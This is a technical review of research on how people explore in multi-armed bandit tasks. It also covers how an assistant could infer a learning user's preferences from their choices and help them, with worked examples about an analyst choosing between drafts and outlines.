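The horizon task compares an option tried once with one tried three times. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017) had participants choose among three decks of cards after six rounds in which the deck was chosen for them. In those rounds, they could see one deck four times, another twice and the third not at all. When the decks had equal average payoffs, participants chose the deck they had never seen on 68% of first free choices, about twice the rate expected by chance.

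Not all of this is exploration. In half of the comparison, the decks gave about 30 points on average, and people chose the unseen deck on 80% of first free choices. A player who expects an unknown deck to give around 50, the middle of the scale, would choose it because it looked better. The other half is better evidence of exploration. There the decks gave about 50 points on average, so the unseen deck no longer had this advantage, but people still chose it on 56% of first free choices, compared with 33% for the highest-scoring deck they had tried.

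Players were no more likely to pick the deck they had seen twice than the one they had seen four times. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues take this to mean that a general liking for uncertainty does not explain their results. It also suggests that people may be most drawn to options they have never tried, and that uncertainty matters much less among options they have tried a little. A first week with an outline could therefore satisfy more of the analyst's curiosity than the formula for an uncertainty bonus implies.

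### Directed and random exploration come apart

If directed and random exploration are separate tendencies, it should be possible to change one without the other. Zajkowski and colleagues tried this with magnetic stimulation, which temporarily dampens activity in a small area of the brain. They stimulated the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, in one session and a control site at the top of the head in the other. The analysis included 25 people who played the horizon task in both sessions.

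After frontal stimulation, people picked the less-tried option less often in long games, but not in short ones. Their information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points, while decision noise barely changed. Using brain scans, Tomov and colleagues later found that activity in much the same region reflects how much less a person knows about one option than about the other.

The evidence for a selective effect is moderate. The key test had a p-value of 0.036, and a sample of 25 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect on random exploration. Finding a significant effect on one measure but not on another also doesn't show that the two effects differ. Still, the experiment and the horizon results together are a reason not to describe a user with a single "exploratory" score. For example, an analyst could lose interest in unfamiliar ways of working but remain just as inconsistent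 from week to week.

Feng and colleagues studied what changes in the decision process when people explore at random. They used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. The signal grows with the difference between the options' estimated rewards. Choices become more random if the signal weakens, the noise grows, or the person lowers the threshold. In a simple case of the model, halving either the threshold or the signal-to-noise ratio doubles the randomness of choice, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone which one changed.

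Response times can help distinguish a lower threshold from a weaker signal, because a lower threshold speeds up decisions in general, while a weaker signal mainly slows down the easy ones. People's response times depended less on how far apart the two options were in long games than in short ones. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model, both the threshold and the signal-to-noise ratio differed between long and short games, but the ratio had by far the larger effect. They conclude that people explore at random mainly because they give reward information less weight, rather than because they decide on less evidence.

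The participants also answered somewhat faster in long games. Another explanation may therefore be that people take less care over a choice when they have five more in which to correct it. The two explanations would look the same to an assistant, and under either one, how good the options look is a poor predictor of the user's first choices when many more remain.

### Exploring in a hurry

Players in laboratory experiments usually have as long as they like to choose. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play 40 rounds of 20 choices among four options. Some rounds had no time limit, while in others players had 400 milliseconds for each choice and earned nothing if they were late.

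Under pressure, the odds that people repeated their previous choice were 1.4 times as high, and they relied less on whether that choice had paid well. They also chose uncertain options less often. When all four options paid the same on average, the odds of picking the one with the most variable payouts were 1.44 times as high without the limit as with it. The effect was less clear when people could choose between a steady and a variable option that were both good (overall odds ratio 1.11, interval 0.80 to 1.53).

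Variable payouts make an option riskier as well as harder to learn about, so part of the shift may be a change in people's appetite for risk. People were slower when they chose uncertain options, which fits the idea that thinking about uncertainty takes effort. Wu and colleagues interpret the switch to repeating choices as a sensible way to save effort when time is short.

A limit of 400 milliseconds is far harsher than a Thursday deadline, but the direction of the effect matters for interpreting a user's habits. If the analyst asks for a full draft five weeks in a row and is rushed each time, those requests are weaker evidence that they like full drafts than five unhurried requests would be.

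### Ordering dinner

Field data can show whether any of this happens when people spend their own money. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, studied orders from an online food delivery service. Their preprint, *Exploration in the wild*, reports 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which appears to use the same orders, identifies the service as Deliveroo and reports 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities over two months.

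Schulz and colleagues found that customers were drawn to restaurants they were uncertain about, as directed exploration predicts. How much customers explored also depended on the average quality of restaurants in their city. And they generalised from features, using what they knew about some restaurants to pick promising ones they had not tried. The models in the previous section mostly treat each option separately, so someone who has enjoyed three Thai restaurants would know nothing about a fourth. Like the restaurant customers, an analyst who liked getting comments on an outline may generalise and expect to like getting comments on a slide deck, without having tried it.

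These patterns come from a very large number of customers, who placed about eight orders each on average. No experimenter controlled what customers knew before they ordered, so the data contain the link between reward and information that the horizon task removes. Someone who orders from an unfamiliar restaurant may want to learn about it, but they may also be following a friend's recommendation or be tired of their usual food. The study makes it more plausible that directed exploration exists outside the laboratory, but it is much less useful for helping an assistant decide whether a particular order was exploratory.

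### Predicting choices without explaining them

Researchers wrote the models described so far by hand, with a few parameters that each have a meaning. A neural network can instead learn to predict choices from records of past behaviour. In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) compared the two approaches on data from 965 people, who each made 150 choices among four options with slowly changing rewards. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict each choice from the person's previous four choices and rewards, and tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training.

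| Predictor | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, given choices and rewards | 72.3% |
| Recurrent network, given choices only | 69.9% |
| Reward-learning model | 68.2% |

The reward-learning model was at a disadvantage because it used the same learning rate and level of randomness for everyone. A habit term or separate parameters for each person might have brought it closer to the full network's performance. Both models did well when one option was clearly best. The full network's advantage was greatest when the options paid about the same, which is also when people explored most.

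The middle row of the table is the most relevant to assistants. A network given no information about rewards predicted people's choices slightly better than a model built around reward, and adding the rewards improved its predictions by only 2.4 percentage points. This is partly because people often repeat their choices, and a record of those repeated choices already contains some information about which options have been rewarded well. People also seem to explore in patterns, such as trying each option in turn. Fintz and colleagues note that participants' pay did not depend on their performance, which may have made such patterns more common.

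An assistant usually sees the user's choices but not the rewards, so it is in much the same position as that network. It could learn to predict that the analyst will ask for a draft on Monday without learning anything about whether drafts help the analyst. Predicting a user's choices well is therefore weak evidence that an assistant knows what the user wants.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, applies the approach on a much larger scale. They further trained an existing language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They reported that it predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models in nearly all of the experiments. Critics objected that this does not make Centaur a model of how people think, and some showed that it still predicted choices well after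 they had removed or altered the task instructions. Binz and colleagues had already tested it with new cover stories and on a bandit problem with an added third option, and it still predicted choices well. These tests show that its predictions extend beyond the exact tasks it was trained on, but they do not settle whether it predicts by tracking what people value or by completing familiar patterns of choice. The reward-blind network raises the same doubt.

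### Learning the wrong lesson

Every model in the previous section assumes that people attach a reward to the option that produced it. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) found that people also attach it to features they know to be irrelevant. In their first experiment, 504 people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes or leaves. The colour determined the chance of a reward, and each option's side of the screen was random. The experimenters told participants this and required them to pass a quiz on it before starting.

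Ben-Artzi and colleagues isolated the effect of location by looking at choices where neither colour had been on offer the time before. With one wording of the instructions, participants went back to the same side 47% of the time after a win and 44% after a loss. With another wording, the figures were 48% and 43%. The effect is small, but people who relied more on location chose the better colour less often. The influence of a reward also faded with each further choice, as it would for someone learning at a fixed rate.

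Another 158 people played 200 rounds a day for three days, and practice did not weaken the effect. If anything, it was stronger on the last day. In a third experiment, the experimenters made location matter instead of colour, and people then learned values for colour.

Bias can be hard to distinguish from learning. An analyst who tends to pick whichever option the screen lists first may have a fixed habit, or may have learned to favour that position because a good report happened to follow. A learned preference will come and go with results, so it will look like a change of mind about drafts or outlines. An assistant that always shows the options in the same place cannot distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for the option shown there, and it may be teaching the analyst to favour the position.

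### How much does one task reveal about a person?

If learning style is a stable trait, a person's behaviour in one task should predict how they learn in another. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, a 2026 preprint, gives reason to doubt this. It covers 120 healthy adults and six tasks, three in which people had to infer a hidden state and three in which they played slot machines. The correct answer changed from time to time in all six.

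In most of these tasks, an ideal learner revises beliefs quickly while uncertain and more slowly once confident. People came close to this in all three inference tasks and in a slot-machine task with three options and positive rewards. In a version with two options, and in one where players had to avoid losses, the speed of revision barely changed with confidence on average. This was because some people behaved like the ideal learner, while others revised their beliefs most when they were most confident.

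With two options, the reversed pattern did not measurably hurt people's performance. In the loss version, 22 of the 53 people used it and earned less as a result. That sample is small, so some of the differences between tasks may be differences between groups of people. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the model, which is new and fairly flexible, although it fitted better than four simpler ones. Even so, changing the number of options or the framing of rewards seems enough to change how healthy people appear to learn. A designer who fits a learning profile to the analyst's weekly reports has little reason to expect it to hold for emails, let alone for a decision about pensions.

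### From points to a person using an assistant

The laboratory results support some general expectations about users. An analyst who has just started a long job is more likely to try working from an outline than one who leaves next week. The analyst will probably be more drawn to the first try than to the fourth, and will probably give too much weight to the most recent result. The numbers from the laboratory do not apply to this work, because a bonus of 8 points on a slot machine has no equivalent in weekly reports and the analyst rarely knows how many reports are left to write.

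An assistant also lacks the experimenter's controls. The horizon task works because the computer dictates the first four choices, but an assistant that did this would be deciding what its user learns. When users choose freely from the start, the options they know least will mostly be the ones that disappointed them early, so it will be hard to interpret why they return to those options later.

Delay adds another problem. Slot machines pay at once, while the analyst has to wait for a meeting that may go well or badly for many other reasons. If people credit the wrong feature even when the reward appears within seconds and they know which feature matters, they are unlikely to do better in the analyst's situation. Experiments with delayed feedback are closer to that situation. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants made a series of exploratory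 choices and received reward feedback only at the end of a round. They sometimes avoided uncertain options, which was associated with faster decisions. Avoiding these options gave them less information but did not impair their learning. A user who sticks with familiar options for a while may therefore still be learning.

Rewards are also harder to score in real work than in a game, where there is a single score and everyone knows that higher is better. The analyst cares about saving time, being able to defend the report and perhaps enjoying the work, and may still be learning how much each of these matters. Suppose the analyst keeps choosing outlines because they are more pleasant to work from, but the assistant records only whether the report succeeded. In that record, the analyst repeatedly chooses an option with a lower success rate and little history, so a model fitted to it would give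 them a large information bonus. The assistant would wrongly infer that the analyst chooses outlines out of curiosity, because the record leaves out that the analyst already knows they like them.

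## Inferring what a user wants while the user is still finding out

An assistant that sees a user's choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ but none of the rewards faces the inverse bandit problem, which is to estimate the average reward $\mu_k$ of each option from the choices alone. Chan and colleagues defined the problem as a step towards assisting a learner, and *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how accurate the estimates can be.

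Usually the observer can infer only the differences in value between options. Most learners would choose the same way if every option's reward were ten points higher, so an assistant may learn that outlines suit the analyst better than drafts without learning whether either is any good. The observer must also assume something about how the user turns experience into choices, and many of its conclusions depend on that assumption.

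### Why noisy optimality ignores order

The usual formula for a noisily optimal chooser is

$$P(a_t = k) = \frac{e^{\beta \mu_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \mu_j}}$$

This is the softmax rule from earlier, with the true averages $\mu_k$ in place of the user's current estimates. The parameter $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

Nothing on the right-hand side changes from week to week. If the analyst chooses A $n_A$ times and B $n_B$ times, the probability of the whole record is therefore

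$$P(A)^{n_A}\,P(B)^{n_B}$$

The best-fitting gap between the options, $\mu_A - \mu_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(n_A/n_B)$, depends on how many times the user chose each option, but not on the order of the choices. With $\beta = 5$, four As and two Bs imply that A is better by about 0.14, whether the Bs came first, last or in between. With $\beta = 1$, the same record implies a gap of 0.69. Both values of $\beta$ fit the choices equally well, so a careful user with a slight preference looks the same as a careless user with a strong one.

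### Two records with equal counts

Suppose one analyst's choices over six weeks are AAABBB and another's are ABABAB. Each chose A and B three times, so if we assume their choices are noisily optimal, we would conclude in both cases that neither option is clearly better.

Suppose both analysts follow the strict form of win-stay-lose-shift, so they repeat an option after a success and switch after a failure. Each choice then reveals the previous week's result. In AAABBB, the analyst repeated the same option after weeks one, two, four and five, so those reports succeeded, and switched after week three, so that report failed. The result of week six is unknown. Starting from a uniform prior, two successes and one failure give A a posterior mean of $3/5 = 0.6$, and two successes give B a posterior mean of $3/4 = 0.75$.

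In ABABAB, the analyst switched after every report, so all five known results are failures. Three failures with A give a posterior mean of $1/5 = 0.2$, and two failures with B give $1/4 = 0.25$.

The first analyst has two ways of working that mostly succeed, while the second probably needs a third option. An assistant that only counted choices would treat them alike. These estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for A and B in the first record, and they depend on the analysts following the rule exactly. But modelling learning also helps when people learn by other rules. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming the correct learning rule gave better estimates than assuming noisy optimality for all five kinds of learner.

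### What exploration gives away

Once a user has finished learning, their choices reveal only which option is better. If the analyst now works from an outline every week, the assistant can infer that B is better than A but not by how much, because a small gap and a large one would produce the same record. Guo and colleagues show that a user who is still exploring can also reveal the size of the gap, because how soon they give up on an option depends on how much worse it is.

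One kind of learner they study tries every option in turn and keeps an average for each. The learner drops an option once its average falls below the best one by more than twice a margin of error. With minimal exploration, that margin is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of choices and $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried each remaining option. The observer never sees the averages. But the learner kept the option one round earlier and has now dropped it, so the gap must be close to $2C$. If $T$ is 1,000 and the learner drops an option after 100 tries, that option is about 0.74 points worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner drops it after 400 tries, the gap is about 0.37. An observer who doesn't know the exact margin can still infer that an option dropped after a quarter as many tries is about twice as far behind.

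The same idea works for a learner who uses an uncertainty bonus. When the learner switches from a poorer option to the better one for the last time, the difference between the two options' bonuses roughly equals the difference between their estimated rewards.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error in estimating an option's value cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner tries it. Their methods come close to that limit, and an observer who could see the rewards would achieve about the same rate. Someone who learns quickly and soon abandons bad options therefore provides little evidence of how bad they are. In the simulations, estimates were more accurate for learners who lost more reward through exploration.

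Not every exploring user is informative in this way. Suppose someone picks options at random for the first 100 of 1,000 choices, regardless of the results, and then sticks with the one that did best. The record shows which option that was, but the random choices don't show how much the options differ in value. Similarly, an analyst who decides in advance to try each method for three weeks would produce AAABBB even if every report failed.

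The learners in that work were simulations with a known rule, and unlike people, they never chose at random while learning. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners with some randomness, including those who use Thompson sampling. It tries to recover the gap the learner currently believes in, which may differ from the true gap.

In one version with two options, the believed gap is

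$$m_A - m_B = (\sigma_A + \sigma_B)\,\Phi^{-1}(q_A)$$

where $q_A$ is the probability that the learner chooses A and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the S-shaped curve from earlier. The observer can work out the standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ from the number of times the learner has tried each option, provided it knows the learner's prior uncertainty and how much single rewards vary. Suppose both are 0.1. If the analyst chooses A 70% of the time, they believe A is better by about 0.10. At 99% the believed gap is about 0.47, and at 99.9% it is about 0.62. An assistant that watched for a hundred weeks could hardly tell the last two apart.

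The method also requires estimating $q_A$, which can't be done from a single choice. In one of their main simulations, Petriconi and colleagues let the learner update its beliefs only after batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, so that the observer could count choices made under the same beliefs. The analyst writes one report a week and may change their mind after each, so the assistant may not see enough choices made under the same beliefs to estimate $q_A$.

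Even a perfect estimate of the analyst's beliefs would not show what is good for the analyst. In the fruit experiment from the first section, people ended up underrating what they had not tried. An assistant that inferred those beliefs and acted on them would repeat the mistake.

### Users who respond to recommendations

Users often accept or reject an assistant's suggestion instead of choosing from a full list. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models this by assuming that the user rejects an option only if another is clearly better, updates their estimates only from options they accept, and keeps the rewards private.

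"Clearly better" has an exact meaning in the model. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each option, which in its simplest form is

$$m_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\eta \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the user has accepted it, and $n$ is the total number of acceptances. A user with a larger $\eta$ is more willing to explore. The user rejects an option if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another option's range.

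Suppose $\eta = 1$ and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. After accepting each of two options ten times, the user will reject one only if it has averaged about 1.5 points less than the other. After a thousand acceptances of each, a difference of about 0.25 is enough. A rejection is therefore much more informative than an acceptance, which shows only that the option has not done clearly worse than the other.

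A user who has been unlucky with the best option may still reject it by mistake, and then receives no new reward that could correct the error. If the assistant saw the rewards, it could notice how little evidence the user had, but here it sees only the rejection.

The width of the ranges determines how long the assistant must wait before it can trust rejections. The probability that a given range misses the option's true average is at most about $2/n^{\eta}$, so with $K$ options, the probability that at least one range misses is at most about $2K/n^{\eta}$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the assistant needs about $(2K/\delta)^{1/\eta}$ acceptances. For $\eta = 1$ and two options, it needs 40 acceptances for an error rate of 10% and 400 for an error rate of 1%, which would take nearly eight years at one report a week.

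The number of interactions therefore grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, so lowering $\delta$ from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. If the assistant saw the rewards, the number would grow only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, which the same change would double. Yao and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the extra interactions. They construct two situations that have different best options but in which the user may well respond identically. An assistant with too few acceptances can't reliably tell the two apart, so it must sometimes choose wrongly.

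Their own method first collects acceptances, moving on from an option whenever the user rejects it. It treats a rejection as final only later. In simulations with 100 options, halving the permitted error rate from 1% to 0.5% raised the average number of recommendations from 20,344 to 40,246, as the theory predicts.

A simpler method recommended each option equally often and picked the one users accepted most. With two options and about 437 recommendations, it was right 82% of the time, while Yao and colleagues' method was right 100% of the time, to the precision reported. In these tests, the simulated users followed the assumed rule exactly. When a tenth of their answers were random, a version that waited for several rejections succeeded in at least 91% of the reported cases.

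*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a second model, which relaxes the assumption that the user follows one particular rule. The assistant offers two items at a time and sees which one the user picks. Each item has a set of features, and the user's estimate of an item's value becomes reliable only after experience with similar items. The user may prefer items they are uncertain about, avoid them, or switch between the two.

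The errors in this model depend on what the assistant has offered before. If it has mostly offered the analyst help with drafts, the analyst will judge that kind of help well and help with outlines badly. The analyst may then turn down a useful offer of comments on an outline, and the assistant may take the refusal as a preference and make fewer such offers, even though its own earlier suggestions helped cause the refusal.

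Yao and colleagues give a method that lets an assistant learn a user's tastes without knowing the exact rule by which the user is learning them. The method keeps a region of possible tastes and uses the user's choices to rule out parts of it. Its total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is larger for users who learn more slowly or explore more strongly. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average loss per round about tenfold. At $\gamma = 0.25$ the reduction is only about threefold, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the guarantee gives no improvement.

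### When users follow good advice

An assistant can also lose its evidence by giving good advice. In *Deviation-Based Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2021) study an assistant that learns from cases where users depart from its recommendations. In their example, a navigation app has current traffic data, while local drivers know which roads are dangerous. If a local driver refuses a recommended road although it is empty, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road.

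As the app improves, drivers have less reason to refuse its advice. They know it has traffic information they lack, so they follow the advice even when the app is slightly wrong about the roads. If $w$ is the width of the app's remaining uncertainty, the probability that the app learns anything from a driver's choice is at most $e^{-C/w}$ for some constant $C$, once $w$ is small enough. Halving $w$ squares this bound, so a bound of one in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand. The app almost stops learning while its advice is still imperfect, and the small losses add up over many drivers.

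A user who follows a recommendation may only be assuming that the assistant knows best, so the choice may be no evidence of what the user wants. If an assistant suggests a full draft every Monday and an analyst accepts every time, an assistant that models the analyst as noisily optimal would become more confident with each acceptance that the analyst wants full drafts.

Komiyama and Noda find that adding one message lets the app learn again. When the app estimates that two roads are about equally good, it tells the driver so and recommends neither. The driver then chooses using their own knowledge, and the app learns from that choice in which direction its estimate was wrong. Under this policy, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many drivers use the app, and in one simulation it was 99% lower than with plain recommendations.

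The drivers in this model are experts, though. An analyst who has never worked from an outline has little private knowledge to contribute when the assistant withholds its advice. The assistant will still learn more from the analyst's choice than from blind agreement, but much of what it learns may be a guess.

### Learners and teachers

Some users know what they want and make choices to teach the assistant. For example, the analyst might reject a usable draft to get shorter drafts in future. An assistant that assumes the rejection is an honest evaluation will conclude that the draft was bad.

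Peltola, Celikok and colleagues (2018) model such a user in *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*. The assistant presents one item at a time and asks whether it is relevant. A passive user answers according to the item's relevance, while a teaching user considers which items each answer will bring next. The teaching user follows the noisy-optimality formula, but the exponent contains the value of future items. If the user plans only one step ahead, the formula does not include the current item's value.

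The assistant can learn which kind of user it faces instead of deciding in advance. Peltola and colleagues combine the two models with a weight that the assistant learns along with the user's goal. Suppose a passive user would say yes to an item 80% of the time and a teaching user 20% of the time. If the two kinds of user are equally likely at first, a "no" makes the odds four to one that the user is teaching. But those percentages depend on what the user wants, which the assistant is still trying to infer.

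In simulations, performance dropped markedly when the assistant assumed that a passive user was teaching, while the combined model did about as well as the correct one. In a user study, ten university researchers tried to guide an assistant to a target word by answering up to 15 questions. The combined model earned significantly more reward than the passive one after 12 questions. Participants' answers during the task also worked better than the relevance ratings they had given beforehand, which suggests that they adapted their answers to the assistant. Peltola and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the improvement came from users having a useful understanding of the system.

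All ten participants knew the target word from the start, so the study does not show how to distinguish a teacher from a learner. Timing is a poor guide because both have the most reason to make odd choices early on, learners because that is when they know least, and teachers because that is when the assistant knows least.

A more promising approach is to look at what makes the user's choices change. A user who is learning should change course after a surprising result, such as a meeting that goes badly, while one who is teaching the assistant should respond to its mistakes, perhaps by rejecting the same kind of draft more firmly. The assistant could also tell the user that it will keep no record of a session, which removes most of the reason to teach it but not the reason to try something new. This approach would still miss people who do both, such as an analyst who tries outlines out of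 curiosity and exaggerates their reaction so that the assistant remembers it.

### Different wants, same choices

In some cases, no record of choices could settle the question. For example, an analyst who wants to master both methods may stay with one until it succeeds and then switch to the other, which is the reverse of win-stay-lose-shift. The table shows what each rule implies about the two six-week records, again with a uniform prior.

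| Record | Stay after success, switch after failure | Switch after success, stay after failure |
|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | A 0.60, B 0.75 | A 0.40, B 0.25 |
| ABABAB | A 0.20, B 0.25 | A 0.80, B 0.75 |

The two rules lead to opposite conclusions, both about which option is better and about whether the options are any good. More data would not show which rule an analyst follows. An analyst who follows the usual rule and succeeds with A 70% of the time will stay with A 70% of the time, and so will one who follows the reversed rule and succeeds with A 30% of the time. Any record of choices has the same probability under both combinations of rule and success rates, so an assistant that prefers one combination is relying on an assumption about people.

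This assumption may be good, since most people probably do return to what works. An assistant can also seek a different kind of evidence by asking the user how past choices turned out. A learner may be unable to say which option they prefer, but they can often say whether last week's report went well. If the analyst says that week three succeeded, but switched from A to B afterwards, that rules out the strict form of the usual rule. Asking is less useful when results take months to appear, or when the user answers in order to teach the assistant.

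Watching for longer helps in other cases. The analyst who planned to try each method for three weeks will eventually finish the trial and choose, and that choice will be informative. But further watching stops being informative once exploration ends because, as Petriconi and colleagues point out, a learner who has settled on one option behaves almost the same under many different beliefs about the others. Waiting also leaves the user without help they might have had earlier.

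An assistant can instead keep both explanations. Suppose it gives the usual rule odds of nine to one. After AAABBB, its combined estimates are 0.58 for A and 0.70 for B, a smaller gap than the usual rule alone would give. The odds will stay at nine to one however many more choices the user makes, because both explanations predict the same choices. In such cases, keeping both prevents the assistant from becoming overconfident but cannot show which one is true. The combined model of Peltola and colleagues, by contrast, worked well partly because passive and teaching users gave different answers, so the assistant could learn which kind of user it had.

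## Assisting a user who is still exploring

Once an assistant acts on what it has inferred, it also changes what the user learns next. Chan and colleagues study this with the assistive bandit, a bandit problem that a user and an assistant play together. Each round has three steps:

1. The user proposes an option, based on which options the pair has tried and how well they paid.
2. The assistant chooses an option, which may differ from the proposal. It knows all earlier proposals and choices, but none of the rewards.
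3. The user sees which option the assistant chose and receives the reward.

In the report case, the analyst might ask for a full draft and receive comments on an outline instead. The assistant makes the final choice, but only the user sees the rewards, so the assistant has to learn about them from the user's proposals. An assistant that accepts every proposal does exactly as well as the user alone. Chan and colleagues ask when an assistant can do better.

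### Helping a user who already knows

A noisily optimal user is easy to help. Suppose the user proposes option $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$ and proposes the best option most often, with probability $f^*$. The assistant simply chooses whichever option the user has proposed most often so far. It goes wrong only while a worse option leads the count, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Adding up the expected losses over all rounds therefore gives a finite limit:

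$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

Suppose outlines lead to a successful report 20 percentage points more often than drafts, and the analyst proposes outlines 90% of the time. The formula limits the pair's total expected regret to 0.5 successful reports, however long they work together. Without the assistant, the analyst would lose an expected 0.02 successful reports a week by sometimes proposing drafts, and this loss would keep growing, passing 0.5 after 25 weeks. If the analyst proposes outlines only 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 9.9, because the assistant needs much longer to tell which option the analyst proposes more often.

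A user who is still learning is harder to help. In an ordinary bandit problem, no strategy can keep regret below a fixed limit for every possible set of rewards, and with the best strategies regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An assistant that sees only the user's proposals has no more information than a player who sees the rewards, so it can't avoid this growth.

A weaker goal is consistency, which means average regret per round falls towards zero. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can achieve this if the user most often proposes the option with the best average so far. The assistant reserves some rounds for trying each option regardless of what the user proposes, and makes these rounds rarer over time. In all other rounds, it chooses the user's most frequent proposal.

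For example, the assistant could choose A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and B in the round after each of these. These reserved rounds make up about 6% of the first thousand rounds and 0.2% of the first million, so the average loss per round from them shrinks toward zero. But each option keeps being tried, so the user's averages approach the true ones and the user eventually proposes the best option most often. The assistant makes up for too little exploration by the user and also filters out slips. Consistency is only a long-run guarantee, though. With one report a week, this schedule would override the analyst's choice in up to 14 weeks of the first year and try each method seven times.

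### How copying locks in a mistake

Without the reserved rounds, the same assistant can fail permanently. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner with two options, one whose average reward the user already knows and one the user has never tried.

Suppose the known option succeeds 50% of the time and the untried one 70% of the time, and the user tries the new option first. If it fails, which happens with probability 0.3, its average is 0 and the user returns to the known option. Results from the known option don't change the new option's average, so the user never proposes the new one again. An assistant that copies the user's most frequent proposal, and breaks ties by taking the latest one, will choose the known option from the second round on. From then on, the pair averages 0.2 fewer successes per round than it would with the new option.

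Early successes do not guarantee that the user will stay with the new option. If they give up on it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, the probability that they ever give up is $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%. Across many such users, the long-run loss averages about 0.086 a round.

Watching for longer makes an early misjudgement of this learner worse, because after a hundred rounds the assistant has seen 99 proposals for the inferior option and one for the new, better one. With a noisily optimal user, longer observation would correct the mistake. An assistant that modelled the learning would recognise that all 99 proposals may follow from a single bad result, and could choose the new option again despite them. If the next two trials both succeed, which happens 49% of the time, the user's average for the new option rises to two in three and they start proposing it themselves.

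### A poor learner who is easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a weak strategy for someone working alone. If two options succeed 70% and 50% of the time, the user leaves the better one after 30% of tries and the worse one after 50%. They therefore choose the better option in only 62.5% of rounds and average 0.075 fewer successes per round than if they always chose it, however much experience they have.

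With the right assistant, the same user can reach the lowest regret any player could achieve. Each of the user's moves reveals the previous reward, as in the six-week records earlier, so the assistant can follow the best strategy for a player who sees every reward.

The proof requires the user to apply the rule to the option the assistant chose, even if the user had proposed a different one. If the analyst asks for a draft but receives comments on an outline, and the report succeeds, the analyst must ask for an outline next. The proof also assumes yes/no rewards. If reports could range from poor to excellent, a decision to stay would show only that the last report was good enough.

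How well people learn alone is therefore a poor guide to how well they will do with help. The user's proposals don't even need to express a preference. Chan and colleagues point out that a user who proposed one option after every success and another after every failure would be just as easy to assist.

They also prove how much information the assistant needs. If it chooses a worse option with probability at most $f$ in some round, the proposals up to then must carry at least

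$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which of the $N$ options is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. For an error rate of 10%, this is 0.8 bits with four options and 2.6 bits with sixteen. With two options the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no requirement. Proposals can't convey what the user has not found out, so the pair must also try each option often enough. An assistant that always chooses its current best guess will fall short of this.

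### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated users. Each game had four options with randomly drawn success rates and lasted 50 rounds. Five kinds of user each followed a different learning strategy: ε-greedy choice, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, an uncertainty bonus with softmax noise, or the Gittins index. A sixth kind was noisily optimal, for comparison. Each assistant was a neural network trained on many games with one kind of user.

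The previous section mentioned the advantage of assuming the correct learning rule, which the researchers measured in a separate test of inference alone. After five choices, they scored how much probability the assistant's estimate placed around the true success rates. A score of zero meant the estimate was no better than the uniform prior. When the assistant assumed the correct learning rule, scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.95. When it assumed noisy optimality, scores were negative for three of the five learners, so it would have done better to ignore those users' choices. Even the correct rule barely improved on the prior for Thompson sampling and the noisy uncertainty bonus, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03.

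In the full game, assistants trained on the same kind of user they assisted reduced regret for four of the five learners. The win-stay-lose-shift user's regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The fifth, the Gittins learner, already chose nearly as well as possible and did slightly worse with an imperfectly trained assistant. In general, users whose early proposals revealed more about the best option had lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

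The researchers then paired each assistant with every kind of user, including those it had not been trained on. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance, for some of these pairings.

| User's actual rule | Assistant assumes the correct rule | Assumes ε-greedy | Assumes Gittins index | Assumes noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
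| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
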